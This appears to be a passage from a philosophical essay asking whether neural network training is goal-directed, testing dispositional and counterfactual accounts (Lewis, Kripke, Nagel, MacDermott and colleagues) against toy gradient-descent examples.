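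Weight decay can mimic optimization of the loss. Suppose the gradient is switched off by mistake in the two-weight network, so that each step only multiplies both weights by 0.99. From (2, 1), the product falls from 2 to about 1.01 in 34 steps and the loss falls from 0.5 almost to zero, so training would appear to be working. By step 100 the product is 0.27, and the loss is back up to about 0.27. Trying a different start exposes the mimicry sooner, since from (0.5, 0.5) the loss rises from the first step.

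Chance is a problem for conditional analyses of dispositions even when nothing interferes. *Minkish dispositions* describes dispositions that a thing has although it might not display them when the stimulus occurs, and argues that these refute Lewis's analysis as well as the simple one. Mini-batch training is often like this. In the one-weight model with targets 1 and −1, a step from w = 0.5 raises the average loss half of the time, so we can't say that the loss would fall if training took a step. But the loss falls in expectation, and the process still seems to tend to lower it.

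### A suitable proportion of cases

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed in 2008 that a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. A glass is fragile because it would break in enough of the ways someone could drop it, even if some drops would leave it whole. The proposal covers many exceptions together, so we don't first have to decide whether they are finks or masks. It also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another.

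The milder version of counterfactual robustness has this form, because it requires a function to fall with at least some stated probability. Under this version, two spikes in fifty language model runs don't show that training fails to lower the loss. It also allows comparisons between candidates. For example, the loss always falls under gradient flow, while a² + b² fell throughout in only about 10% of runs from normally distributed starts.

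The proportion depends on how we count cases, however. In the bowl, the loss falls at every step from every start if the learning rate is below 0.5, and eventually rises from most starts if it is higher. Suppose the cases are learning rates between 0.001 and 1. If we draw them evenly, about half are below 0.5. If we draw them evenly on a logarithmic scale, which is closer to how engineers usually try them, about 90% are. If a "suitable" proportion is 80%, the same training process meets it under the second method but not the first.

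Ordinary life roughly settles which drops are relevant to whether a glass is fragile, but for training someone has to choose the relevant cases. This is the same difficulty as choosing the variation class. Raising the required proportion also can't exclude rivals that fall in every run, such as the remaining path length in runs of finite length under gradient flow.

### Kripke's objection

Saul Kripke raised a different problem for dispositions in 1982, while discussing what it is to mean addition by "plus". Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Their past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise always gives 5. An obvious reply is that the person is disposed to answer 125, not 5, when asked for 68 plus 57. Kripke objects that people's dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too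 long for anyone to take in, and that they include dispositions to make mistakes. If what people mean is whatever they are disposed to answer, someone who regularly forgets to carry means some other function and never gets a sum wrong.

Training has the same finite limits. Suppose a second schema matches ½(ab − y)² for every target the computer can store but requires an output of 5 for any larger target. Every run of the code fits both schemas, so both pass the test however wide the variation class is. We would naturally choose the simpler one. Kripke replies to similar suggestions that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses but doesn't explain what fact would make one of them true.

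This matters less for training than for meaning. We want to say that a person who means addition has a definite answer for numbers that nobody will ever add. Someone who uses training code doesn't need a definite answer about targets the code can't process, so two schemas that differ only on those targets can both count as the objective.

The objection about errors is harder to answer. Suppose a programmer wants an output of 1 but types a target of 2. Training then reduces ½(ab − 2)² from every starting point, and the test correctly identifies this as the function the process descends. But the test gives no basis for saying that the process has gone wrong. Bedau makes the same complaint about purely behavioural accounts of goals, on which a broken system is directed toward whatever wrong state it now maintains. To call the 2 an error, we have to mention what the programmer wanted. Kripke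 thought the same about machines, since a physical machine's behaviour alone doesn't determine which of its outputs are malfunctions.

Treating exceptions as masks brings the problem back, because a mask blocks what the process would do under normal conditions, and someone has to say which conditions are normal. If normal learning rates are defined as those at which the loss falls, the claim that the loss falls under normal conditions is true by definition, and anyone could defend a² + b² in the same way. Stating the conditions without mentioning the candidate isn't sufficient either. "Training shrinks the weights when ab starts above 1" is true of the two-weight network, and its condition doesn't mention a² + b².

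People have reasons to use small learning rates whatever they think the objective is, for example because large steps make the weights diverge. Nobody has a comparable reason to start with ab above 1. So the defence against Kripke's objection depends on how and why people train networks, as well as on the dispositions of the training process.

### Would the process change if its effects did?

A test of counterfactual robustness checks whether the same function still decreases when the circumstances change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent, roughly, as something that would behave differently if its behaviour had different effects. The paper uses this definition to build an algorithm that finds agents in data, because people who analyse the safety of AI systems often assume which parts are agents without much justification.

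To apply the idea to training, suppose that the network's output is 2ab instead of ab, with the target still 1. Gradient flow from (2, 1) then ends at about (1.755, 0.285), where ab is 0.5, instead of at (1.817, 0.550). The final weights change as needed to bring the loss to zero again, so in this sense training adapts.

Training adapts only to the effects of the weights on the loss. Suppose the network sorts mushrooms, and mistaking a poisonous one for an edible one turns out to be deadly instead of unpleasant. If nobody edits the loss, training will end at the same weights as before. A system made up of the engineers and their code would adapt to the danger, since the engineers would increase the penalty for such mistakes. Like Woodward's interventions, this example supports the view that training optimizes the stated loss rather than a function such as remaining path length.

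The ball is still a problem for the rough version of the definition. Tilting the bowl changes how the ball's height depends on its position, and the ball comes to rest somewhere else. If height counts as an effect of the ball's position, the ball adapts just as training does. To exclude the ball, one has to deny that taking up a position is an action, and then it's hard to see why taking up a set of weights would be one.

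In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) measure how well a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, predicts what a system does. For each attainable level of expected utility, they find the most random behaviour that attains it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond that level. They then score how well the best of these behaviours predicts the system. A higher score means that the system's performance on the utility function is less likely to be an accident.

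In a single choice between two actions, a system that always takes the better one scores 0.69, one that takes it 90% of the time scores 0.37, and one that chooses at random scores 0. The scores use natural logarithms and measure improvement over random guessing. A system that takes the worse action 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because its low utility predicts its choices equally well. Anyone using the score to find an objective therefore has to check separately whether the system pursues or avoids it.

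A single step in the one-weight model shows how much the score depends on how the choices are described. Suppose the choices are "up" and "down". At w = 0.5, a full-batch step always moves w down, toward the minimum, so it scores 0.69 for lowering the average loss. A mini-batch step moves w up by 0.05 or down by 0.15 with equal probability, so it scores 0 for every utility function, even though the expected loss falls because the downward steps are longer. Counterfactual robustness in expectation detects this tendency, but the score misses it unless the description of the choices includes their sizes.

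### Goals in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They find problems with the assumptions behind attempts to infer goals from behaviour and attempts to locate them in a model's internal states. They suggest studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

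A rolling ball is an old example for this view. In the "Intentions" section of *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky remarks that someone who didn't know about gravity might think the ball wanted to go down, but that "the impression of intention is only in the watcher's mind". He then considers Builder, a program that stacks blocks and rebuilds its tower if someone knocks it down. Builder seems to want a tower until we learn that it only keeps finding blocks and stacking them.

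Nagel left open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other processes always has an objective basis. Suppes quotes him recalling that, before Newton, people thought of falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and stopped when they understood the physics better. As Suppes describes it, Nagel's independence condition also depends on what people know, because it requires variables that no known law of nature connects. By that standard, a system could stop counting as goal-directed when someone discovers a law connecting its variables.

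Bedau gives three arguments against making goals depend on human interest. First, it would mean that goal-directed systems would not exist without humans, although some undiscovered forms of life surely have goals that no one has thought about. Second, people take no interest in most of the goals that organisms have. Third, someone may care a great deal whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl, but that does not give the marble a goal.

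The observer's contribution is easier to locate in the case of training. Someone has to choose the variation class and decide between functions that pass equally well. But once the class is fixed, which functions fail does not depend on anyone's opinion. A sceptic about goals can therefore accept that the test's results are objective, and still reasonably deny that passing the test makes a function something that training wants.

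### Where the parallel with training fails

A woodpecker that finds no grubs in one tree flies to another. Gradient descent does nothing comparable, because it responds only to the local slope. In the one-weight example with two minima, gradient flow stopped at the higher one, although the lower one was just across a small hill. Training is persistent in Nagel's sense only against disturbances that leave it on the right side of the hill. The same is true of the ball, and this limit is a good reason to say that training tends to go downhill, not that it wants to reach the bottom.

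Some accounts of goal-directed behaviour also require that a system can stop for the right reason. *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, by Barandiaran and Rama, requires that a system start an action in relation to a goal, adjust it to disturbances, and end it meaningfully, for example by recognizing success or giving up. Training clearly meets only the second requirement. An engineer starts the run, and in many cases it ends after a fixed number of steps. The fifty language models in *PolyPythias* all trained for the same number of steps, regardless of their loss. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, the founders of the cybernetic approach, required less. They contrasted a snake's strike, which is too fast for the snake to correct, with behaviour guided by continuous feedback from the goal. Training has that feedback, since it compares outputs with targets at every step.

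A disposition also has to belong to something. A fragile glass on a shelf is the same glass that would break if someone dropped it. A training run is an event that happens once, so it can't be run again from another starting point. The disposition to lower the loss belongs instead to the code, the data and the computer, which outlast the run. Tugby (2024) counts thermostats as goal-directed and considers even the water cycle, so on his liberal view this arrangement might qualify as well. But the dataset may change next week and the code next year, and each change leaves a slightly different arrangement with a slightly different disposition.
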